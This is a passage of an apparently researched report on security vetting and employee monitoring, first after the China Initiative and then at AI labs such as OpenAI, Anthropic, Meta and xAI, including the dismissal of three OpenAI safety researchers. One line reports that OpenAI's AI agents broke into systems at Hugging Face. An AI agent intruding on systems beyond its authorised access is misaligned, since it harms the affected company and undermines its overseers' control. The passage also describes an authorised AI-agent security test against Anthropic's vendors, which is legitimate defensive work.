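It is harder to tell how many scientists stopped applying for grants. Among those who planned to keep applying, 95% said their research relied on grants, and many of the reluctant scientists may have needed the money just as much. Xie and colleagues note that applications to the National Science Foundation fell by 17% overall between 2011 and 2020, and by 28% among Asian American scientists. But most of that period was before the China Initiative, so the larger fall may have had other causes.

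A relatively small number of scientists left. Xie and colleagues tracked moves through the addresses on published papers. By 2018, four to five times as many junior scientists were already returning to China each year as in 2005–2010, and by 2021 it was five to six times as many in most fields. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarising the later journal version of the study, reports that departures to all countries rose by 75% after 2018 and that two-thirds of those who left went to China. The crackdown should not be blamed for all of that rise, because returns to China were already climbing steeply and Chinese universities were offering growing budgets and high status.

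### Did their research suffer?

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) is the best measurement of the effect on research. It compares 35,140 US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had published with colleagues in other foreign countries but not in China.

In the comparison group, a scientist's papers from a given year had a raw average of 114 citations for 2015–2018 and 48 for 2019–2021. Most of that fall is normal, because newer papers have had less time to attract citations. In the group with past ties to China, the average fell from 384 to 147. If it had fallen in the same proportion as in the comparison group, it would have been about 161, so the actual figure was about 9% lower than expected.

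After adjusting for each scientist's earlier record and for differences between the groups, Jia and colleagues estimate that citations fell by about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 12%. The number of papers in the main medical database fell by only about 2%. Scientists in the China group had been publishing about six of these papers a year each, so a 2% drop is roughly one fewer paper per scientist every eight years.

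Fewer citations could mean that the research was weaker or that readers had become less willing to cite these scientists, and Jia and colleagues cannot tell which. Papers without Chinese co-authors may also reach fewer readers in China, which would reduce citations even if the work was just as good.

Very few of these scientists had been investigated. Public records showed 214 cases by July 2021, equal to 0.6% of the China group. Even if all 214 people had belonged to that group, been cited about as often as the rest and stopped publishing altogether, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.6%. Most of the drop must therefore have come from people nobody had accused. The drop was also no larger at universities known to have had an investigation than at others.

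Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists to find out why. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had to close a laboratory almost entirely. Others still had their funding but felt they had to choose between federal money and Chinese colleagues, because any mistake in reporting a collaboration might bring intense scrutiny. Ending a collaboration could mean losing equipment, students or a whole line of research, and two scientists said their best work had been with colleagues in China. Scientists did not replace these projects by working more with other countries.

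### How much of this was due to vetting?

Jia and colleagues' comparison reflects everything that affected scientists with ties to China after 2018, including NIH's checks, the prosecutions, worsening US-China relations and China's pandemic restrictions. The pandemic cannot explain all of the gap, which opened in 2019 and remained when they left out papers about COVID. But it may have widened the gap in 2020 and 2021, when China's borders were largely closed.

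Some of the results point to NIH in particular. The loss of citations was about 2.7 percentage points larger for every 14-point increase in the share of a field's papers with NIH funding. Asian scientists in the China group lost about a further 7% of citations on their NIH-funded papers but did no worse than others on the rest of their work. This pattern fits scientists avoiding NIH grants, as many in Xie and colleagues' survey said they wanted to do, better than it fits general hostility towards China.

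Worsening relations could explain other results just as well. The loss was about 6 points larger for every 4-point increase in a field's share of papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists, and anything that made such work harder could have caused this. A more recent experiment shows that suspicion of China can affect research without anyone vetting the scientists involved. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (2026), Furnas, Jia and colleagues asked US policymakers and scientists to judge research proposals that were identical except for the country of a key collaborator. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal unconditionally when the collaborator was in China rather than Germany. Asian scientists reacted much as others did.

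Fear of vetting is hardest to separate from fear of prosecution, because the two programmes began within three months of each other and a scientist filling in an NIH form could reasonably worry about both. A disclosure form is much more frightening when a mistake on it might lead to an arrest, and fewer scientists might have avoided grants if universities had handled omissions with a warning and a corrected form. Hostility outside work also played a part. In Xie and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents had been insulted outside work in the past year, and they were more likely than the others to consider leaving.

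Secrecy is easier to rule out as a cause at the universities, because NIH mainly funds research that scientists publish openly. At the weapons laboratories, its effects are harder to separate from those of other causes. Los Alamos had done secret work since the 1940s and still attracted Chinese postdocs until the Lee case, so secrecy alone had not put them off. But the department tightened its controls on unclassified information around the time it introduced polygraphs, and a scientist who left in 2000 could have been reacting to the controls, the polygraphs or Lee's treatment.

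In June 2024, an advisory panel to the Department of Homeland Security concluded that the China Initiative and the suspicion around it had a chilling effect on research, according to JD Supra's *NIH Disavows China Initiative, Offers ‘Trusted Asians’ Support But Cases, Questions Linger*. *Pandora's Box* reports that NIH's director acknowledged a "difficult climate" for Asian researchers that year and promised to repair relations. But prosecutions of Chinese researchers have continued. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a partisan outlet, describes a *Science* magazine investigation into cases at the University of Michigan and Indiana University.

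NIH could help researchers isolate the effect of its checks. They would need to compare scientists who depended on NIH money in 2018 with others in the same field who had similar ties to China but whose funders were not investigating anyone. Both groups would have faced the same prosecutions, travel restrictions and public hostility. If citations had fallen by, for example, 12% among the NIH-funded scientists and 7% among the others, the difference of 5 percentage points would be a fair estimate of the checks' effect. That estimate would be too low if scientists without NIH grants had also become more cautious after seeing what happened to their colleagues.

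## What do AI labs monitor now, and how have their staff responded?

The biggest American AI companies have tightened their security, but they confirm few details of how they monitor staff. Anthropic says it vets its employees and monitors for insider risk, while most accounts of security at OpenAI and Meta come from unnamed sources. Employees have protested most openly at Meta and xAI, against tracking software that the companies did not present as a security measure. The closest thing to evidence of how staff respond to security monitoring is a dispute at OpenAI, where three dismissed safety researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. No published survey appears to have asked AI lab staff about monitoring.

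### What the companies confirm

In November 2026 the Financial Times described how technology companies were responding to foreign spying. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. The table adds details from other reports.

| Company | Reported practice | Source |
|---|---|---|
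| OpenAI | Closes off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles | Unnamed |
| OpenAI | Keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules | Unnamed |
| OpenAI | Uses a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks | One unnamed person |
| OpenAI | Restricts access to sensitive work | The company |
| Anthropic | Vets staff, controls their access and monitors for insider risk | The company |
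| Anthropic | Recruits from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles | Unnamed, though a job advert describes such a role |
| Meta | Keeps other staff out of the Superintelligence Lab's building | Unnamed |
| Meta | Records keystrokes and clicks to train AI | The company |

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it takes protecting its technology, data and people seriously, without confirming or denying the measures in its offices.

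OpenAI's leak-tracing tool is the most intrusive item on the list and has the weakest source. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report in The Information that cites one person familiar with the matter. When an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to the tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It then identifies the files and channels that contain the published information and the people who had access to them. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the tool has ever identified a leaker.

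A tool like this produces a list of people who could have leaked something, and most of them will be innocent. Suppose an article contains one detail that appeared both in a document 300 people could open and in a Slack channel with 200 members, 50 of whom could also open the document. There are then 450 possible sources. If a second detail comes from a file that only 6 of those people could open, the list shrinks to 6. If there was only one leaker, at least five of the six are innocent and may still face questions. The leaker might not be on the list if they heard both details over lunch. An engineer who reads widely will appear on more of these lists than one who keeps to her own project, so engineers who know about the tool have a reason to open fewer documents.

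Job adverts show what skills the companies want investigators to have, though not how often they use them. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese-language article, describes an OpenAI advert for a senior investigator who can run complex cases lasting months. The evidence may come from system logs, access records, digital forensics, public sources or interviews. Candidates need at least eight years' experience, a US security clearance and skill with several kinds of monitoring software, including tools that gather security logs from the whole company, detect sensitive data leaving it and flag people whose behaviour suddenly changes. In early 2024, OpenAI had advertised for a less senior insider-risk investigator with three years' experience.

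Software that looks for sudden changes in behavior could easily flag people who are going through a hard time. A researcher whose marriage is ending may start logging in at three in the morning, as may someone who is copying files to sell. A considerate investigator might help the divorcing researcher, who would probably still prefer not to explain the divorce to the security team.

Anthropic has advertised for an internal risk investigator whose work includes technical alerts, full investigations and "sensitive interviews" with employees. According to Huxiu, the advert puts the company's people ahead of its data and infrastructure. This could mean protecting employees as well as investigating them, since the job includes assessing outside threats to staff. Anthropic also expects its investigators to use Claude, its own AI, to speed up their work.

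Anthropic has confirmed more about its monitoring than the other labs have, but it is unclear whether it repeats its vetting after hiring or looks at credit and arrest records. In October, before selling shares to the public, it filed its *Form S-1* (2026) with the US securities regulator. Constantin reports that the company described people using false identities to apply for jobs and expected more of them to apply. It also warned investors that foreign states and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. Companies list many remote risks in these filings, partly because investors may sue over one they left out, so the warning about pressure does not show that anyone has been pressured. It does help explain why a lab might want to keep checking people it has already hired.

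At Meta, even senior vice-presidents reportedly need approval before visiting the Superintelligence Lab's building in Menlo Park. Restricting access to a building doesn't require monitoring the people inside it. The privacy might even suit the researchers who work there, as the curtains suited the phone-factory workers in Bernstein's experiment, but colleagues elsewhere in the company lose an easy way to learn from them.

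Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable account of how it monitors its staff, and there seems to be no detailed press report on the subject. Google has a motive to monitor them. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports that the Justice Department indicted a former Google software engineer in March 2024 on charges of stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

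None of these reports describes an AI lab running anything like the government's automated record checks, but some security professionals think labs should. Huxiu quotes a former US assistant secretary of state who is now chief security officer at the security company Verkada. He recommends that companies whose work affects national security check applicants' backgrounds, finances and social media, use a polygraph where necessary, and keep checking employees' finances after they join. A lab that followed this advice would create most of the problems seen among cleared workers, and its staff would have no equivalent of the government's published guidelines on how debts are judged.

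### Counting the new security staff

Many articles on this subject repeat the same hiring figures, which Reuters compiled for a report on 12 November 2026 using data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) repeated them two days later. Anthropic hired 9 people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to the time of the report. OpenAI hired 9 in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. At both AI labs, hiring in 2026 had already reached about 2.4 times the 2025 total.

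These figures cover "counterintelligence", which is a broader category than staff monitoring, and some of the jobs probably deal with outside threats. Anthropic, for example, was advertising for a threat-intelligence engineer to track hostile hacking groups and search for signs of intrusion. It is unclear how Revelio decided which jobs to include. Huxiu's summary dates Anthropic's first figure to 2023, but the body of the article gives 2024, as Ma does.

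The labs have also put former intelligence officials in senior positions. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, and in August 2025 it made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security. Anthropic set up a national security advisory council in 2025 whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. These people know how governments catch spies, but they may also bring habits from organisations where employees accept far more scrutiny than most software engineers do.

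### Why the labs are worried

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, who was charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the allegations. Prosecutors say he concealed the device in toilet paper. He also allegedly used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and work out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to the court filing, he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, and a court may yet reject some or all of the allegations.

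If the allegations are true, record checks would probably not have helped, because nothing alleged would show up in a credit report or an arrest database. A government contractor's employee would have had to report close ties with a foreign national, but someone planning to bug his employer is unlikely to do so. Logs of what he asked the AI tool might have raised suspicion earlier, although an engineer could look up an executive's travel for ordinary reasons. The charging document included surveillance video of a man looking behind the television where the recorder had been. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded from the case that AI companies should tighten employees' access to sensitive information.

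Five people told Reuters that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about lax security with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

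OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the main repository does not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. One of Reuters' sources said an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve security infrastructure. The Justice Department announced the arrest two months later, so the recording case probably did not prompt this work, though it may well have made it more urgent.

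The employees in Reuters' report wanted tighter limits on who could see what, which suggests that researchers don't simply dislike security. A researcher could consistently support such limits and still resent the company reading everyone's messages.

Labs also face threats from outsiders. Huxiu recounts that in early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and stole details of the company's technology from employees' posts. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites a December report that security assessments had placed both companies below Level 3 of a RAND security framework. Monitoring staff would do little against a hacker who doesn't use an employee's account, but it might expose one who logs in with a stolen password and behaves unusually.

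Monitoring also creates records that outsiders could steal. Huxiu reports that, as part of Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities, a security firm called Cathedral attacked the outside services Anthropic used for human resources, customer records and IT. In under 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, employees' pay and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic said that only a limited number of systems were involved and that the agent did not reach its code or model weights. If a lab also kept files on its researchers' debts and counselling, a similar break-in could give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to approach.

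The chief executives may be a bigger gap. Huxiu quotes a recruiter of security staff as saying that security teams have no veto over what executives do. Junior researchers who have to explain their own foreign friendships may find that hard to accept.

### Keystroke tracking at Meta

In the spring of 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers that recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in certain applications. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, explains that the company wanted examples of how people use computers so that it could train AI agents to do the same tasks. Meta said it would not use the data in performance reviews. The programme collected much the same information as insider-risk and productivity monitoring, but its stated purpose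 was different.

Employees asked how Meta would avoid capturing their health and financial details, since the software could monitor their use of Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. When someone asked how to opt out, he replied that this was not possible on a company laptop. The software did not run in Europe, where privacy and employment law prevented it, according to Platformer.

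The question about health details matters even though security was not the purpose of the monitoring, because a screenshot could capture a message to a therapist or a demand from a lender. An employee who used to book counselling appointments from her desk might switch to her phone, which is a minor inconvenience, or might put off booking until she gets home and then forget.

The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) describes flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in meeting rooms, beside vending machines and in toilets at several US offices. The flyers directed people to a petition and cited the federal law that protects employees who organise for better conditions. Staff in Britain had already begun a drive to join a union.

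By early July the petition had more than 1,500 signatures. In *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, Tolomia (2026) reports that Meta then let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time. It let three groups opt out completely: remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who could not easily keep a laptop plugged in, and those who regularly handle sensitive information. A security system would include the last group, because their activity is the most important to record.

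The executive who announced the changes said the company had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and control over the timing, which is fairly good evidence that the protest affected the programme's design. Ravid and colleagues' pooled studies suggest that people find monitoring fairer when they have some control over it, so the pauses may have eased some of the resentment. Meta has published nothing that would show whether they did.

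The number of signatures is harder to interpret. The 1,500 signatures equal about 1.9% of the 78,865 employees Meta had before it cut about 10% of them in May. The share among monitored staff was probably higher, because the software covered only employees in the United States. Many who objected may not have signed, since few people want their name on a complaint a week before redundancies. But some signatories may have been angrier about the job cuts, or about training software that could replace them, than about having their keystrokes recorded. The petition shows that well-paid technology workers will organise against tracking even when their employer says it is not used to assess them, but not how many would object to monitoring aimed only at theft.

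Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff that the company was not using the data for surveillance or to track performance. Employees had to rely on his word, because the company could later use the same recordings for either purpose.

### Tracking software on personal computers at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a smaller dispute in July 2025. It told the employees who tutor its chatbot, Grok, to install a programme called Hubstaff, including on their own computers if they had no company one. According to The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Puts His AI Company's Employees Under Surveillance*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, the software recorded websites, applications, keystrokes and mouse movements during working hours, and took screenshots. The company said that this would streamline work and give it a clearer view of what tutors did each day. One employee called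 it "surveillance disguised as productivity".

After Business Insider asked for comment, xAI told tutors without a company laptop that they could wait to install the tracking software until they received one, but it did not drop the tracking. The objection to using personal computers succeeded, and it may be an easier point to win than whether an employer should track people at all.

xAI was monitoring the productivity of people who rate and correct a chatbot's answers, so the case is weak evidence of how research scientists would react to a security programme. But productivity and security monitoring can become hard to tell apart. An employment lawyer told Business Insider that xAI could also justify the software as a way of protecting trade secrets, in which case the next question would be whether a less intrusive method would work. Employees who have already been given one reason for the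 tracking may doubt a later one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A month earlier, The Information had published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the security team called the three into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team suspected them of passing design details to an outside AI safety researcher, partly in self-deleting messages.

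Searching a personal phone goes further than insider-risk monitoring, which usually covers the employer's own systems. The three may have been free to refuse, but someone under investigation by their employer could reasonably fear that refusing would look like guilt.

The Justice Department announced the arrest in the recording-device case 12 days after the dismissals, though Free Press Journal presents the dismissals as following the arrest.

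In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to The Information and say its article undermined their own work. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and Free Press Journal report the reasons each of the three gave for their dismissal.

| Researcher | The reason, by their own account | Their reply |
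|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, an outside group investigating a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at the company Hugging Face | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | She had permission, had asked IT to end the access, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
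| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Huxiu reports that OpenAI also denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot judge whether the three broke its rules or the company made a serious mistake.

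The two sides disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak and colleagues say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that conduct that had been normal a month earlier became grounds for dismissal. OpenAI could settle part of this by publishing its policy on outside contacts as it stood in September. Publishing evidence about individuals would be harder, because they have a right to some privacy and might sue.

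The three also write that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they did before. They had worked there until a week earlier, so they were well placed to hear this. But they had just lost their jobs and were trying to change the company's behaviour, and they name no current employee who has stopped doing anything. The lack of named supporters is also weak evidence against their claim, since frightened employees would be unlikely to speak publicly. Before the dismissals, staff seem to have been fairly willing to put their names to a cause. The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier.

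Fear could spread well beyond the people OpenAI investigated. In Jia and colleagues' study, scientists with past ties to China lost citations even though almost none of them had been under investigation. A similar effect at OpenAI would depend on how dangerous outside contact now looks to the remaining staff. Suppose a safety researcher is deciding whether to call METR about a worrying test result. If the call is worth 4 units to her and her job is worth 400, she will call only if she thinks the risk of losing her job over it is below 1%. In September she might have put that risk at 0.2%. If she knows of about 100 colleagues who deal with outside groups, and three of them have just lost their jobs, she may now put it at 3%. Her expected loss would then rise from 0.8 to 12, which is more than the call is worth to her, so she would not call.

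That could happen even if OpenAI was right. If the three did mishandle secrets and she never would, her true risk may be no higher than before, but she can't know that without knowing what they did. Some of the new caution is useful to the company, because it may stop a real leak. But a vague threat deters careful, authorised conversations as well as careless ones, and a leaker who already hides what he does may not change much.

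It is also hard to say how much of any fear comes from monitoring, because employees also learned that colleagues had lost their jobs, that security staff had asked to see personal phones, and that the company would not explain in detail. A lab with the same monitoring but a slower, better explained disciplinary process might have frightened far fewer people.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Huxiu, he had earlier warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and he considered his dismissal political. Both disputes concerned what staff may show to outside researchers, and in both the employees thought they were doing ordinary work, while OpenAI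 described it as a breach.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The need for such rules will probably grow. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly committed to giving independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If he keeps that commitment, many more of the company's researchers will talk to outsiders as part of their jobs and will need to know what they may say.

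## Which of these costs would be larger or smaller at an AI lab?

Monitoring would probably harm foreign researchers, open discussion of results and willingness to raise safety concerns more at an AI lab than at a government agency. Fear for one's career may be weaker at a lab, because a researcher who loses her job can often find another at a rival. But a lab employee who comes under suspicion has fewer rights than a worker with a security clearance. Nobody seems to have measured these differences, so they are inferences from who the labs employ, how they work and what the law allows.

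### Researchers from abroad

With few exceptions, only US citizens can hold a security clearance. AI labs recruit from a much wider pool. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, that about 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a tracker from the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38% of those who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Neither figure describes a particular lab's staff, because the labs don't publish that data, and many of these people may since have become US citizens.

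Workers with security clearances must report close continuing ties with foreign nationals. If a lab copied this rule, a researcher from Shanghai might have to report her parents, her oldest friends and half her team. The security office would learn little from so many reports, and she would have a reason to avoid getting close to people. The damage could spread well beyond the people questioned, as it did among American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China.

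Foreign staff at AI labs already have a reason to worry about losing access to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees at US labs from the most advanced models. A researcher who has been through this could easily see a questionnaire about her relatives as a step towards barring her permanently.

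She may also have more to lose than a citizen. Someone on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

AI labs have good reasons to ask about foreign ties, since China actively recruits researchers and a government can put pressure on relatives who live under its control. Just Security recommends judging people by their contacts and conduct, as American arms-export rules already allow, and not by nationality alone. This is fairer than a ban, but the contacts those rules cover include regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their nationals, so anyone who visits her parents in China every year would be covered.

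### Leaving for a rival

Unlike a clearance holder, a lab researcher can look for an employer that monitors less. California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, makes this easier by voiding nearly all noncompete agreements. This should make her less afraid of losing her job and more likely to leave if she resents the monitoring.

Unvested shares weaken that freedom. Technology companies often pay staff partly in shares that become theirs over several years, and people who leave early usually forfeit the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seeing a psychologist is worth 10 to a researcher. Her decision depends on what losing the job would cost her:

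| What happens if she loses her job | Loss | She seeks care if she thinks the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| A rival hires her and replaces her shares | 50 | 20% |
| A rival hires her but does not replace them | 200 | 5% |
| No lab will hire her because she is a suspected leaker | 550 | 1.8% |

Only the last of these makes her more cautious than the cleared engineer, whose threshold was 2.5%. Lab staff should therefore fear ordinary dismissal less than a contractor fears losing a clearance, but an accusation of leaking could frighten them more.

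Equity can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel even vested equity if a departing employee refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sam Altman said the company had never done this, and OpenAI removed the term.

Departures are also a security problem. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examined how rivals and spies could obtain the research ideas behind AI models. The experts consulted for it thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees. Trade-secret law still binds researchers who resign, but they remember what they learned, so a lab whose monitoring drives them to competitors could lose some of the knowledge it was trying to protect.

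### Talking about results

AI research ideas can be very valuable and easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey the idea behind such an improvement. The same lunch conversation might help a colleague rescue a failed experiment or reveal the method to a competitor's informant.

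Weapons laboratories have limited what colleagues may tell one another since the 1940s, and the people who join them expect it. Many AI researchers come from a field where publishing results is normal, and AI labs have often shared information freely internally, as OpenAI did with most of its code. New restrictions would therefore take more away from AI researchers than from most cleared scientists.

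Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one main defence, dividing research into compartments and letting people see only what they need. At their strictest level, nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They acknowledge that this is particularly hard in AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas.

Some of this harm comes from restricting access and would occur even without monitoring. Monitoring adds to it if it gives people a reason not to open files they are allowed to read, as OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool does.

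### Raising safety concerns

Outsiders usually have limited access to a lab's unreleased models, so employees may be the only people who can notice a dangerous test result or a broken safety commitment. If the lab makes them afraid to report such problems, it loses a safety check as well as some goodwill.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against covered employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates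 to anyone who uses it.

SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. SB 53's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and private evaluators such as METR, which was central to one of the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

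Federal law also protects cleared workers by forbidding agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a lawful disclosure. These workers too may doubt that this protection would work in practice. But many of them can go to an inspector general, a watchdog with legal powers to investigate, and a private lab has no real equivalent.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the measures for their second-lowest security level, alongside basics such as disk encryption. This makes sense because someone with a trusted way to report a problem has less reason to leak it. But they also list surveillance of the content of employees' communications two levels higher. An anonymous channel would do little to reassure an employee if the security team could read her messages to the attorney general.

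### What can a lab employee do about a wrong decision?

A worker with a security clearance knows the 13 criteria that officials will apply, and normally gets written reasons before losing it. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5220.6* (1992), contractors' cases can go before an administrative judge and then an appeal board. The directive also provides for travel orders so that people who gave statements against the worker can testify.

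Most private employees in the United States work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. A lab employee can sue if she has evidence that she was dismissed for an illegal reason, such as discrimination or retaliation, or if the company broke her contract, but she has no general right to a hearing on whether the security team got its facts right.

California does give her some rights when her employer hires an outside firm to investigate her background. According to Just Security, the employer must explain the nature and scope of the inquiry, get her written permission and let her request a copy of the report. These rights matter most to innocent people, who can use the report to point out that the bankrupt Li Wei in the court record is someone else.

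Some security specialists think these rules are an obstacle. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". His concern is reasonable, because a spy could learn from the report what investigators had missed. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send labs only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for a few roles.

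Either change could leave a researcher worse off than a cleared worker or an ordinary employee. Her career would depend on a government judgment, as a cleared worker's does, but she might not get the written reasons or the hearing that a cleared worker gets. Foreign researchers would probably face this most often. Congress or the agencies could avoid the problem by letting researchers appeal any such recommendation.

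### Health claims and chatbot conversations

Security staff should not be able to look up which employees have seen a therapist through the company's health plan. Federal privacy rules prohibit a plan from giving an employer identifiable medical information for employment decisions without the employee's authorisation. If the company pays claims itself, a few people who administer the plan may see some of this information, but they are not allowed to use it to decide who gets promoted or dismissed.

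Those rules do not cover everything an employee does at work about her health. Ordinary monitoring records may include a calendar entry, a message to her manager or a visit to a clinic's website on a company laptop.

Logging conversations with the company's own chatbot is a newer problem. Just Security recommends that labs log what employees type into internal models and what the models reply, because a model can generate export-controlled information on demand. The log would also include a researcher's questions about whether her panic attacks were normal. Each lab's policies largely determine who can read the log, and a chat on a work account may not be private.

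At most companies, an employee could use a personal chatbot account to keep such a conversation from her employer. At an AI lab, her employer may also run the chatbot. The lab's privacy promises to customers should keep its security team out of her personal account, but she has to trust the lab to keep those promises to her as well.

### Proposals to vet staff more heavily

Calls for tighter security go back several years. The Washington Times (2024) reported that investigators from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, had heard of lab employees working on their laptops at a nearby Starbucks. One of the firm's founders said American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis". The firm withheld details to protect its sources. The State Department had worked with the firm but said the assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

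That year RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which drew on interviews with 31 experts and defined five levels of security, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. An insider-threat programme appears at the third level and occasional tests of employees' integrity at the fourth. The fifth requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information held in special compartments. The experts disagreed most about the measures at the top two levels that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

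*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the fifth security level. It would assign every job in the company to one of five sensitivity levels and have everyone fill in a "Private SF-86" modelled on the government's form.

| Level | Some of the requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Agree to monitoring; periodic criminal-record checks |
| 3 | Report foreign contacts; accept limits on second jobs |
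| 4 | Give notice of travel; interviews with the employee and her references |
| 5 | Accept intensive monitoring and restrictions after leaving |

Employees would be rescreened every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Cleared contractors submit an updated questionnaire only every five years, so a junior employee with ordinary access could be formally rescreened more often than an engineer with a Top Secret clearance.

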